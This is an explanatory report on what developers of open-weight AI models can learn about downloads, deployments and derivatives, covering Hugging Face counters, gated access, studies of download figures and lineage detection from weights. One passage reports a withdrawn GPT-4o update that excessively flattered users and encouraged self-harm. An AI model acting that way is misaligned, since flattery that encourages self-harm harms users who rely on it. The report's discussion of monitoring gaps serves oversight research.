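# What an Open-Weight AI Developer Can and Cannot See of How Its Models Are Used

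## Where a model goes after its weights are published

Anyone can download and run an open-weight AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1, Z.AI's GLM and OpenAI's gpt-oss. People who download such a model can run it on their own hardware, change it and pass it on without further contact with the company that trained it.

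The developer loses sight of most of these copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) is a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a company that publishes open-weight models. It states that after download, the developer has no central point from which to observe how people use, adapt or redistribute the model, though some indirect signals remain. How much a developer can still find out depends on who keeps which records and whether they share them.

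### Weights, inference and endpoints

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight release, describes weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. Running the finished model is called inference. Software turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications to predict the next piece of text, and repeats the process for each piece that follows.

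That procedure does not require the developer's involvement. A weights file is data and cannot send information back to the developer by itself. The program that loads the file may send telemetry (usage data) to the program's maker, but that is usually not the company that trained the model.

With a closed model, the weights stay with the developer. The user's program sends a request to an endpoint, a network address that accepts text and returns the model's output, and the model runs on the provider's machines. The provider handles every prompt and answer, whether or not it keeps them. With downloaded weights, the user runs the model on a processor they own or rent, and no request reaches the developer. Many developers publish the weights and also sell access through their own endpoint, but they can log only the use that goes through that endpoint.

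"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Tse and colleagues point out that most releases called open source leave out the training data and pipeline. This difference hardly affects who can see how a model is used, since the weights alone are enough to run it.

### The path of one file

Suppose a developer releases a model with eight billion weights, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), so that the file takes up about 16 gigabytes. The developer uploads it to Hugging Face, the main public site for storing and distributing model files. Whenever somebody requests the file, Hugging Face's servers can record the time, the network address and, if the person has logged in, the account. By default, the developer sees a running total of downloads, which Hugging Face counts by its own rules. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues,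 2026) gives a total of over 3 million downloads a month for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. That figure shows strong demand, but the developer cannot tell from it how many people or organisations downloaded the model.

A developer who wants to know who downloads its model can gate it. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Gated models*, users must then share their username and email address with the developer before they get the files, and the developer can ask for more information. Gating is off by default. When it is on, Hugging Face approves every request automatically unless the developer changes the setting, and it grants access only to individuals, not to whole organisations. The developer may therefore have a long list of email addresses, some of them throwaway, and no dependable way to tell which belong to people acting for a bank or a ministry.

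A stranger downloads the file, rounds each weight from 16 bits to 4, and uploads the result, called a quantized model, under a new name. The size of a weights file in bytes is roughly the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight, so the copy shrinks from 16 gigabytes to 4, usually with some loss of quality. For large models, this saving determines who can run them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the hardware needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. At its original 16 bits, the model needs at least 810 gigabytes of memory and 11 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost about $300,000 in early 2025. At 8 bits, it needs half the memory and 8 processors, for about $200,000.

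The stranger's copy has its own page and its own download total. The hub keeps the same kinds of records for it as for the original, and the developer can read whatever the page shows publicly if it finds the page. A gate on the original does not carry over to the copy, so people can download the quantized version without filling in the developer's form. Tse and colleagues note that re-uploaded derivatives (models others have made from the original) do not reliably preserve even the original's restrictions on use.

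Many companies require their programmers to download software through an internal repository rather than directly from the public internet. JFrog's *How to download private/gated models from Artifactory using HuggingFace Repositories* explains how to do this for models with Artifactory, JFrog's repository product. After the first download, the repository can serve later requests from its own copy. The company's server then records which employees and machines took a copy, while the hub may record only one download, and the total the developer sees rises by at most one.

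Other set-ups can inflate the download count. Dell Enterprise Hub, a catalogue of models packaged for Dell's servers, offers some software containers that download the weights from Hugging Face when they start. A firm that starts such containers often could add many downloads to the count for one installation. A download total can therefore overstate or understate use, and a developer cannot tell which from the total alone.

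The company copies the file from its internal store to a rented server. Solaiman and colleagues count this as self-hosting, because the company runs the model even though someone else owns the hardware. The cloud provider knows who pays, for how many hours and for which processors. It does not ordinarily know which model the company runs, let alone the prompts. The company can log every prompt, but has little reason to send those logs to the developer. If it accidentally leaves the server open to the internet, outsiders who scan for such machines can find it.

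If the company instead pays a hosting service to run the model and return its answers, that service handles the prompts just as a closed provider would. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, recommends that such hosts monitor use directly, but acknowledges that monitoring may be infeasible for models people download and run elsewhere.

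Developers do not know how others use their models unless a deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from customers, and then passes the information on, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, draws on three workshops and 87 papers and makes this point repeatedly. Hosts that want to share what they know may be unable to, because their activity logs may contain personal data that the law forbids them to share without consent, or because they have promised privacy to business customers.

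Finally, an employee copies the 4-gigabyte file to a laptop from a memory stick and switches off the wireless connection. This takes no special equipment. Solaiman and colleagues mention a relative of DeepSeek-R1 with eight billion weights that runs on a personal computer. The chat program may save a history on the disk, but no other record is created and none leaves the laptop. Outsiders can learn how the model was used only from the user, from a search of the laptop, or from text that the user later sends or publishes.

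Nobody has a good figure for how use divides among these places. Partnership on AI said it was unclear how much people prefer hosted versions to running models themselves. Because the largest models need expensive hardware, much of their use probably goes through hosting services, which could keep logs. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that the cost of serving and fine-tuning frontier models concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. But those actors are also the ones who can afford private servers.

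### Five things one might observe

The path of the file shows that "seeing how a model is used" lumps together five separate facts:

- someone fetched a copy
- a copy is running
- who runs it
- what people ask it to do
- harm followed

Evidence about one aspect of a model's use is often poor evidence about the others. A downloaded model may never be run. A response from an internet address can show that a model is running there, but the address may belong to a cloud company that does not name its customer. A public tender can identify both the model and the buyer without revealing the prompts. Even the full text of a prompt may not reveal its purpose, since a request for a convincing phishing email might come from a criminal or from a company that trains its staff to spot such emails. Harm can also come to light without any of this other information. The victim of a fraud has the message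 but usually does not know which model, if any, wrote it.

### What a closed provider can log

A closed provider, by contrast, can record the account, time, network address, prompt and answer for each request. Casper and colleagues write that this lets the provider check who the customer is, monitor for misuse and enforce the rules of use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds rate limits, investigation of abuse, revocation of access and updates to safeguards, and notes that the developer loses all of these controls over each downloaded copy. The paper argues against open release of the most capable models, but supporters of open release do not dispute that developers lose these controls.

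The logs also have limits. An account shows what someone entered at registration, so a person with a false name and a working payment card can look like any other customer. Solaiman and colleagues point to stolen and leaked API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach an endpoint; the log then records the key's owner instead of the person using it. A reseller can put hundreds of unknown users behind one account. A legitimate app built on a closed model can have the same effect, because the provider may see the app's account but not the person typing. A provider that deletes prompts after 30 days also cannot look up a conversation that the police ask about in the third month.

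Logs also cover only what happens on the provider's own service, so the provider knows what text it returned but seldom learns where that text went. Rao and colleagues note that the developers of Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations with its Claude models, acknowledge that it cannot definitively establish what a user intended. Tse and colleagues likewise call closed providers' view of actual downstream use "narrow".

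| Fact | Closed provider | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone fetched a copy | Does not arise, short of theft | Hub's download total; names only behind a gate |
| A copy is running | Own servers, at once | Hosting services that share data; outsiders who find an open server |
| Who runs it | Account and payment details, sometimes false or stolen | Hosts' customer records, if shared; the operator's own publications |
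| What people ask of it | Prompts and answers, while the provider keeps them | The host or operator, if willing and legally able to share |
| Harm followed | Mostly victims, police and security firms | The same outsiders, who must also work out which model it was |

The closed provider's advantage is greatest in the middle of the table, because it knows directly that its model is running, under which account and with what prompts. Both kinds of developer depend largely on other people to learn about harm, although the closed provider can search its logs once somebody alerts it.

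The developer of a closed model can also act on what it finds. Casper and colleagues recall that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in the same way. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the inability to see use and the inability to withdraw a model as separate distinctive properties of open-weight models. An open-weight developer that learns of misuse can still take down its own hub page, warn hosting services and change its next release, but copies already on other people's machines keep working.

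Developers have published little about how they would track where their models go. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found no mention of techniques for tracing a model's copies and descendants, though they caution that a developer may use a technique without reporting it. The April 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* still lists more advanced methods of monitoring models after deployment as future work.

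For any open-weight model, the practical question is which of the five facts its developer can learn, from whom, and how late. A closed provider can examine a request as it arrives, but the developer of an open-weight model usually has to wait until someone else notices the use, identifies the model and decides to disclose it, which can take a long time.

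## Download counts and access logs on Hugging Face

Downloads are the easiest thing for a developer to find evidence of. Hugging Face shows a download figure on each model's page, and researchers use these figures to calculate market shares. However, Hugging Face counts requests for certain files rather than the people who download them.

### How the counter works

A model on Hugging Face is a repository of files that holds the weights, often split into several large pieces, and some small text files. One of these, config.json, describes the model's structure to the program that loads it. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts only requests for certain "query files", so that one person fetching a model in 30 pieces isn't counted 30 times. By default it looks for config.json, and it also recognises config.yaml, hyperparams.yaml and meta.yaml. Hugging Face's servers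 count these requests as they serve the files, so the user's machine sends nothing extra.

The download count includes both GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which fetch only information about the file, such as its size and version. Programs use HEAD requests to check whether their copy of a file is current. Under the written rule, a program that makes this check every time it starts adds to the count every time, even if it then loads the weights from its own disk. A program set to work offline does not add to the count.

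Software libraries can replace the default with their own rule. For Nvidia's NeMo toolkit, the hub counts any file ending in .nemo. For diffusers, a library for image generators, it counts either the index file that the library loads or any weights file in the top folder, because many people download the weights files by hand.

GGUF, a format popular for running quantized models on ordinary computers, packs a model's weights and description into a single file. The hub has a separate rule for this format and counts every file downloaded, since most users need only one. A person who copies a whole repository containing the same model at 12 levels of compression therefore adds 12 downloads.

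Hugging Face did not always count GGUF downloads. In a thread on its forum, *Need wget download count*, the maintainer of what were then the top trending GGUF weights on the hub, part of a recent Mozilla launch, complained that the download count was zero. The maintainer had told users to fetch the file with wget, a general-purpose download program that requests only the file the user names. Users didn't need config.json, so their downloads didn't trigger the counter. A reply explained that Hugging Face had not yet set up counting for GGUF. Today's rules would count those downloads, but direct-link downloads of a weights file in another format can still go uncounted if no library rule covers that file.

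Other publishers have had similar trouble. In *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, one found that neither direct downloads nor downloads through Hugging Face's Python library were counted. The publisher then added a dummy config.yaml unrelated to the model, and requests for that file did count. In *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, two models stayed at zero for months even though both had a config.json file. The counts appeared after the publisher emailed Hugging Face and removed the "colpali" tag from the models.

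The counter can also rise without any outside user. In *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak asked why a private model showed 11 downloads when its owner had never run it. The answer at the time was that Hugging Face's hosted inference service loaded the model in the ordinary way, which raised the counter.

Even the all-time total can fall. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a programmer who records these totals daily reported that the count for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B fell 8.6 per cent, from 19,704,972 on 8 June 2026 to 18,001,904 on 13 June. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total fell 10.4 per cent over the same days. Hugging Face called this a known issue that its team was working on, but gave no cause. Another participant in the thread said the rules on query files and on GET and HEAD requests still applied, and suggested treating any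 fall as a correction to the count. Anyone who estimates daily downloads by subtracting yesterday's total from today's has to account for such falls.

Hugging Face counts everything that one network address fetches from a dataset within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. The documented rules for models include no such grouping.

### What a paying publisher can see

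The public can see a model's downloads over the past 30 days and its all-time total. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a more detailed dashboard for organisations on a paid Team or Enterprise plan, with a graph for each repository and a spreadsheet of daily and cumulative downloads. From the daily figures, a developer can see whether interest lasted beyond launch week, or whether half of a month's downloads came on a single day. These figures still include repeat downloads by the same user.

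Publishers on Enterprise Plus, Hugging Face's most expensive plan, can pay extra for a log export with one row for every download-related request to their models and datasets. They have to process the log themselves.

| Field | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | When the request arrived; regular intervals suggest an automated job | When, or whether, anyone ran the model |
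| HTTP status | Whether the server sent the file (200), sent part of it (206), redirected the request (302, 307) or confirmed that the requester's copy was current (304) | Whether the requester kept the file |
| HTTP method | Whether the request was a fetch (GET) or a check (HEAD) | The reason for the request |
| Repository name and type | Which model or dataset | Which file or version within the repository |
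| Hashed user ID, for logged-in requests | Repeat visits by one account, and which of the publisher's models it fetched | The account's name, email address and employer |
| Hashed IP address, for other requests | Repeat requests from one network address | The address itself, and so the company or network that holds it |
| Country and region | Roughly where the requesting machine connects to the internet | The user's location, if the request passes through a rented server or a VPN |
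| User agent | The program that made the request, often with its version | The person or product behind the program; a user can also set a false value |

A hash is a scrambled code that is always the same for a given account, but the publisher cannot work back from it to the account. The publisher can therefore count distinct downloaders without learning who they are. It can drop HEAD requests and 304 replies, merge the partial requests that make up one large download, and count each account or address once.

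This produces a much better estimate than the public total, but it can still be too low or too high. A university may put thousands of students behind one address. A rented server may get a new address each time it starts, and a person who downloads once while logged in and once while logged out is counted twice. A single request from Frankfurt could come from a student, a bank, or a cloud company about to run the model for ten thousand customers, and the log rows would look much the same in each case.

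According to Hugging Face's *Download Analytics*, an organisation's administrators can see how many bytes each member downloaded and the date of that member's last download, but not which repositories the files came from. Hugging Face keeps this usage data for 90 days. A model's publisher, by contrast, can see that the model was downloaded, but not who downloaded it.

### Access forms on gated models

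A developer that wants its users' names has to gate the model. It then receives each applicant's username and email address, and can request other information through text boxes, tick boxes, a country list and multiple-choice questions. An example form from Hugging Face has fields for the user's company and intended use. The developer can export a list with each applicant's username, full name on the hub, email address and time of request. It can also approve people by hand, connect the form to its own screening process, or later block someone from further downloads.

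Meta gates its Llama models. Users must share their contact information on the *Llama 3.1 8B* page before they can download the files. In *Request Access to Llama Models*, on its own website, Meta asks for a legal first and last name, date of birth, email address, country, job title and the full name of the applicant's organisation "with all corporate identifiers". It warns that people who ignore these instructions may not get access.

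If applicants answer truthfully, Meta gets their names and employers, which no download log provides. But applicants fill in the form before they get the model, so an engineer who tries Llama for a single afternoon leaves the same entry as one who builds a product on it.

The Llama 3.1 licence adds only a little to what Meta can learn. People may pass the weights on if they include the licence, keep a copyright notice and display "Built with Llama". They do not have to collect recipients' names or report them to Meta. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must identify themselves by asking for a separate licence. Meta also publishes an email address for reports of prohibited or unlicensed use, but this helps only when somebody notices such use and reports it.

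Meta's gate, like any other, does not apply to copies. NousResearch, a group that publishes open-weight models, hosts a copy of Meta Llama 3 8B with no access form. In August 2026 the page showed 251,431 downloads over the previous month. Given how the counter works, there may have been far fewer people downloading it, but none of them had to give Meta a name. Anyone whose application Meta rejects can download the model from the same page.

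### Mirrors, caches and test pipelines

Companies can unintentionally keep their requests for models out of the hub's records. A firm that keeps an internal copy of a model, as described earlier for Artifactory, needs to change only one setting. JFrog tells users to set the variable HF_ENDPOINT to their company server's address, and Hugging Face's Python library then sends its requests there instead of to the public hub. Artifactory can record which model files went into each version of the company's software and each file's checksum (a short code that identifies its exact contents), but these records also stay inside the company.

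Cloud providers can have the same effect, even with a gated model. Exoscale, a cloud company, asks its customer for the access token of a Hugging Face user who can read the repository. It uses the token to import the model and afterwards runs its own stored copy. The developer's access list may then contain one engineer's name for a service that thousands of people use.

Suppose a firm downloads a model once, copies it to its own servers and uses it to answer questions from a million customers. The public counter rises by 1. A second firm has no customers yet, but its automated test loads the model on a clean machine every time a programmer changes the code. If the test runs 500 times a day and makes one counted request each time, the counter rises by 15,000 in a 30-day month. If each run sends a HEAD request for config.json before fetching it, the count under the written rule would be 30,000.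 At the lower figure, 200 automated tests like this one would produce 3 million downloads a month, the level that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has reached.

With the request log, the developer could spot the second firm's steady stream of requests from the same program and exclude them. The log would not show the first firm's million customers, because they never sent a request to Hugging Face.

### Longpre and colleagues' count

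Two research projects have tried to turn download records into a better measure of adoption. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used the better data, Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the paper's nine authors work at the company.

The researchers counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6 per cent of all downloads. The abstract puts the total at 2.2 billion downloads, while the introduction gives 1.7 billion unique downloads for the whole hub, and the paper does not explain the difference. The data also exclude models that their owners had deleted or made private before the researchers collected the records.

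If the records treat the test pipeline as one user, the daily limit cuts its 15,000 downloads a month to 30, but if every test runs from a new address without logging in, the limit may remove very little. The firm with a million customers counts as 1 in both cases.

Even after this step, models from before 2023 had implausibly many downloads. Longpre and colleagues blame outdated software that keeps loading old models without meaningfully using them. Their example is OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta. Few people use it, but vLLM, a popular program for running language models, downloads it automatically as part of its testing.

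For many of their results, the team therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time, reasoning that a better or cheaper alternative usually appears within a year. The filter removes OPT-125M, but it also removes some real use. A hospital that tested a model in 2023 and still relies on it in 2025 would disappear from the results. That may be acceptable for a study of market trends, but it's a bigger problem for a developer worried about misuse, since an old model can still write phishing emails.

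With the filter on, Chinese organisations accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, and US organisations for 15.8 per cent. Most downloads were of small models. In 2025 the mean downloaded model had 20.8 billion weights, but the median had only 406 million, far fewer than the models that get the most attention. Gated models made up roughly 3.6 per cent of downloads, so access forms would cover only a small part of the traffic even if everyone filled them in truthfully.

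Longpre and colleagues describe download metrics as "at best proxies for real usage" and recommend them for judging broad trends and relative popularity. Their public dashboard uses the hub's less precise public figures, so its results differ slightly from those in the paper. Public and cleaned counts can differ enormously. In *Report*, a post on the hub, llama-anon points to a small audio model that showed 758 million downloads in one month and asks whether the counter is faulty. That is about a third of the downloads Longpre and colleagues counted for 851,000 models over five years.

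### The ATOM Report

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers a much narrower group of about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. It leaves out image generators and the small models that programs use for search and classification, which can dominate download figures. Hugging Face gave Lambert and Brand monthly data on six leading developers for November 2023 to 10 July 2025, and their own program has recorded the public totals daily since early July 2025. They also collected benchmark scores, counts of derivative models, and usage shares from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hosted models.

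They cleaned the earlier data with an outlier filter based on the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Suppose a model gets between 10,000 and 14,000 downloads on the middle half of days, so the range is 4,000. With a multiplier of 2.5, the usual version of this filter would flag any day above 24,000, which is 14,000 plus 2.5 times 4,000. It would catch a bot that fetched the model 300,000 times in one day but miss a pipeline that fetches it 500 times every day, because a steady flow becomes part of the normal range.

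From August 2025, Lambert and Brand added unfiltered monthly increases to the filtered baseline. This affects their comparison of the two largest model families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. In September 2025, the two were almost level, at 325.4 million and 323.7 million cumulative downloads. By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million and Llama had 476.0 million. About two-thirds of Qwen's total therefore comes from months without outlier filtering, compared with about a third of Llama's.

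Qwen's lead is probably real. It released many new models during this period while Meta released few, and Lambert and Brand find the same shift among derivative models. The size of the lead is less certain. Cumulative downloads of all the models they track rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later, but the size of that increase is also uncertain because the method changed partway through.

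Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of the downloads in the report. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) combined. Small models are cheaper to run and easier to put into automated tests, so their high download counts may partly reflect how convenient they are for programmers.

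To compare models more fairly, Lambert and Brand propose a Relative Adoption Metric. They divide a model's downloads a given number of days after release by the tenth-highest count among leading models of similar size at the same age. For models with 1 to 5 billion weights, that tenth-highest count was about 24,000 after seven days. DeepSeek OCR had about 302,000 downloads by then, for a score of 12.68. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20.31 in its size class after 180 days. The metric stops small models from overshadowing large ones, but it relies on the same download counts, so a model that test pipelines download often will still score too high.

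Lambert and Brand set out several of these problems themselves. They note that:

- people also download models from other sites, such as the Chinese hub ModelScope
- a large deployment may count as one download, and clouds may serve many customers from a stored copy
- bots, test pipelines and repeated requests inflate the totals, especially for small models
- small models with unusual designs may attract extra downloads because programmers use them to test support for every model of that design

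They still argue that the broad trends hold, because all the usage data available to them correlate strongly with Hugging Face downloads. This is a reasonable argument about the direction of change over several years, but it is not evidence of how many people or companies use a given model.

### Why the two totals cannot be compared

The totals in the two studies look alike, at 2.2 billion and 2.04 billion downloads. The resemblance is a coincidence.

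| | Longpre and colleagues | Lambert and Brand |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 851,000 of all kinds | About 1,500 language models |
| Period | June 2020 to August 2025 | November 2023 to March 2026 |
| Source | Hugging Face's internal records | Data from Hugging Face, then daily readings of the public totals |
| Repeat downloads | One per user per day | No limit per user |
| Other filtering | Under-200 cut-off; for many results, only models less than a year old | Outlier filter up to July 2025, none from August |
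| Total | 2.2 billion in the abstract, 1.7 billion in the introduction | 2.04 billion, though another passage gives "over 3 billion" |

Taken at face value, the figures would mean that 1,500 language models drew almost as many downloads in under two and a half years as 851,000 models of every kind drew in five. Part of the language models' high total reflects real growth after August 2025, when the first study ends, and part must come from repeat downloads, which only Lambert and Brand include. The published totals are not enough to separate the two.

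The choice of method can change which developer appears to have more downloads. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Longpre and colleagues attribute 9.6 per cent of downloads to DeepSeek and 4.6 per cent to Qwen. In Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen had reached 325.4 million downloads by September 2025, while DeepSeek still had only 128.2 million in January 2026. The first comparison leaves out Qwen's older models, which explains some of the difference. The daily limit may explain more, since Qwen publishes many of the small models that automated systems download repeatedly.

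A fair test would apply both methods to the same 1,500 models over the months both studies cover, November 2023 to August 2025. Longpre and colleagues have released their weekly data, so other researchers could try this. The result would show how much of each developer's public count is repeat downloads, though a firm with a million customers would still count as 1.

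## Derivative models listed on public hubs

Some people who download a model change it and upload the result publicly. From these uploads, the developer can learn who has built on its model and sometimes for what purpose, whereas a download count doesn't show what people changed. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are useful examples because each has at some time been the most common starting point for new language models on Hugging Face.

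### The base_model tag

A model's page on Hugging Face can include a model card, a text file in which the uploader describes the model. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, this file can begin with structured data, including a base_model field for the name of the parent, the model from which the new one was made. Somebody who fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B would enter the name Meta uses for that model on the hub. Hugging Face then displays the parent on the new model's page and lets anyone list all the models whose cards list the same parent.

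The field covers four relations:

- a fine-tune, where somebody has trained the parent further on new data
- an adapter, a small file of extra weights that works only together with the parent
- a merge, which combines the weights of two or more models and so has several parents
- a quantized copy of the parent

Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. It infers how a derivative relates to its base model unless the uploader states the relation. Many software libraries add some of this data automatically when they upload a model, but otherwise the uploader has to type it in. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that the field is optional and that Hugging Face does not verify it.

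Sometimes other people request or propose a missing base-model tag. In *Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, Hugging Face employee julien-c asked the uploader of a quantized Llama 3 copy to add the tag. The uploader added it by hand and promised to include it from then on. In *Add base model metadata to model card*, thesunday proposed the tag for a stranger's merged model so that its genealogy could be traced, and the owner accepted. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises uploaders to link quantized copies to the original with the same tag.

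Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that fewer than 30 per cent of models on Hugging Face had a tag naming their parent model. Some of the others have no parent because they were trained from scratch, but the empty field doesn't show which ones.

A model without the tag does not appear in its parent's list, and its own descendants lose their link to the original developer. This matters for language models because people often build on each other's versions. More than 5 per cent of the language models in the atlas are at least five steps below the original. If 70 per cent of uploaders filled in the tag, only 34 per cent of three-step chains would be complete (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

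A correct tag can also stop working if the parent model is removed from the hub. Of 33,870 models that others had named as parents, 1,612 no longer existed. The 3,038 references to one deleted copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, led to a missing page, and Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues had to restore the links by hand.

### A family tree of two million models

The largest study of these tags, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), covers 1.86 million models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg requested Hugging Face's public lists of models 1,000 entries at a time, then fetched each model card separately. They used the base_model tags to link child models to their parents and form family trees.

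The family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 147 models over five generations. IBM's original has 18 direct children, of which 5 are fine-tunes and 13 are quantized copies. Only two of the fine-tunes have children of their own. Some other trees in the data are nearly 40 generations deep.

Each tree covers the descendants of a single model, not a whole brand. Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B, two sizes of the same release, count as separate families, so Alibaba would have to combine many trees to see everything built on Qwen. The study also counts only logged relations. Laufer and colleagues did not examine the weights, so an untagged fine-tune of Llama appears in their data as a model with no parent.

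About 67 per cent of the models had a card. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues studied an earlier, smaller version of the hub and put the share at under 50 per cent in one passage and under 40 per cent in another. A card may contain little information. The median card was 2,073 characters long, around 240 words, and the shortest was 11 characters.

Laufer and colleagues then compared the licences of parent and child models in the 320,065 pairs for which they had licence information. The licences differed in 14.98 per cent of pairs, or about 48,000. Most changes were from a restrictive licence to a permissive one. When a child of a model under Google's Gemma licence had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. The Gemma licence bans some uses and requires people to pass its terms on to anyone who receives a derivative, while Apache 2.0 and MIT do neither. Several Llama licences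 are similarly restrictive, so somebody who downloads a Llama derivative labelled Apache 2.0 may never see Meta's rules.

Laufer and colleagues may be right to suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action, but carelessness could produce much the same pattern. About 30 per cent of derivative models had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", which suggests that many uploaders accepted whatever their software wrote. The licence tag, like the base_model tag, is only the uploader's entry and does not determine which terms legally apply.

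Where both a parent model and its derivative had a model card, the derivative's card was also about half as long on average. A developer tracing successive derivatives of its model will usually find less and less explanation of what each one is for.

### How Qwen overtook Llama

Lambert and Brand, whose download figures appeared earlier, also use the base_model tag to measure which developers' models other people build on. They count a derivative if it has more than five downloads and its parent is one of the roughly 1,500 models they track. They leave out re-uploads in GGUF and in MLX, a format for Apple computers, because small popular models attract so many of these copies.

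By this count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and later fell to 11 per cent. These are shares of each month's new uploads, so Llama's share could fall while people kept using it. If the monthly total had grown fourfold in between, 11 per cent would represent as many new Llama derivatives as 44 per cent did.

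The filter did not keep out spam. Lambert and Brand attribute most of an outlier in June 2024 to spam. They write elsewhere in their report that Qwen became the primary choice as a parent that month, yet they also say Meta led in derivatives during the second half of 2024. Spam may well explain the early date for Qwen's lead. The longer trend is much more reliable, since Qwen held 40 per cent or more of new derivatives from May 2025 to March 2026. But a threshold of five downloads is still weak protection, because automated requests easily raise the count.

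Missing tags could distort the shares too. If the tools that Qwen's users prefer fill in the tag more reliably than other tools, Qwen will look more popular than it is. Nobody has measured whether this happens. Longpre and colleagues found the hub's parentage data so incomplete that they paid annotators to add it by hand for 2,875 of the most downloaded models.

A developer that looks only at its own page can miss most of the demand for its model, because people also download derivatives from other accounts, including copies that add nothing new. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing layer of intermediaries who quantize, adapt and repackage other developers' models. One such intermediary, the account lmstudio-community, had 16.4 per cent of downloads among models created in the year to August 2025, well ahead of DeepSeek. For some of their results, Longpre and colleagues therefore credit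 a derivative's downloads to the developer of the original. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues found that half of the models with descendants had fewer downloads than their descendants combined.

### Finding a parent from the weights

An uploader can leave the parent's name off the model card, but the weights usually still contain evidence of the parent. Training from scratch begins with random numbers, so two independently trained models end up with very different weights even if they have the same size and design. Fine-tuning begins with the parent's weights and normally changes them only slightly. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.99 between the distance separating two models' weights and the number of steps between them in a test tree of 21 models.

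To calculate the distance between two models, a program subtracts each weight in one from the matching weight in the other, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. If a parent had just three weights, 0.50, −1.20 and 0.80, a fine-tuned child might have 0.51, −1.19 and 0.80, at a distance of 0.014. An unrelated model with −0.90, 0.30 and 1.10 would be at a distance of 2.07. Real models have billions of weights, so a close match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

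Distance shows that two models are related but not which came first. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues infer the order from upload dates, because the parent was on the hub before the child in 99.73 per cent of documented pairs. They also assume that quantized copies have no children, which was true of 99.41 per cent of such copies. They look for signs of whether similar models are successive snapshots of one training run, each the parent of the next, or siblings with a shared parent. Comparing only 100 neurons (small units of the network) per model reduces computing time and hardly affects the results.

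They tested the method on three families and compared it with a simple guess that assigns every model to the most common parent:

| Family | Correct parent, simple guess | Correct parent, from weights and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15.03% | 78.87% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.00% | 80.44% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 36.75% | 85.10% |

The method is therefore correct about 80% of the time. For merged models, it takes the parents from the model card when the card names them, so it does not rely on the weights alone.

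A developer often wants to know only whether a model comes from its family, which is easier to determine. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares a sample of a model's weights with stored samples from 37 well-known originals. In their test, it identified the right parent for all 13 models and produced no false positives in 107 wrong pairings. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that another method identified the right family for all 76 derivatives of six originals.

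Bin Adil and Aamir's tool takes about two minutes per model and reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes of a typical model with seven billion weights. Checking a million models at that speed would take one computer nearly four years or a hundred computers two weeks, which Meta or Alibaba could easily afford.

Some changes defeat these methods. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested several methods on versions of Llama 2 7B that others had made smaller by removing whole parts. One common way of comparing weights directly found almost no similarity to the original, though the paper's own method worked well on fine-tuned models. Someone can also deliberately rearrange a model's weights so that it works as before but no longer matches its parent. Weight comparison can never detect distillation, where a developer trains a separate model on another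 model's answers, because the two models share no weights.

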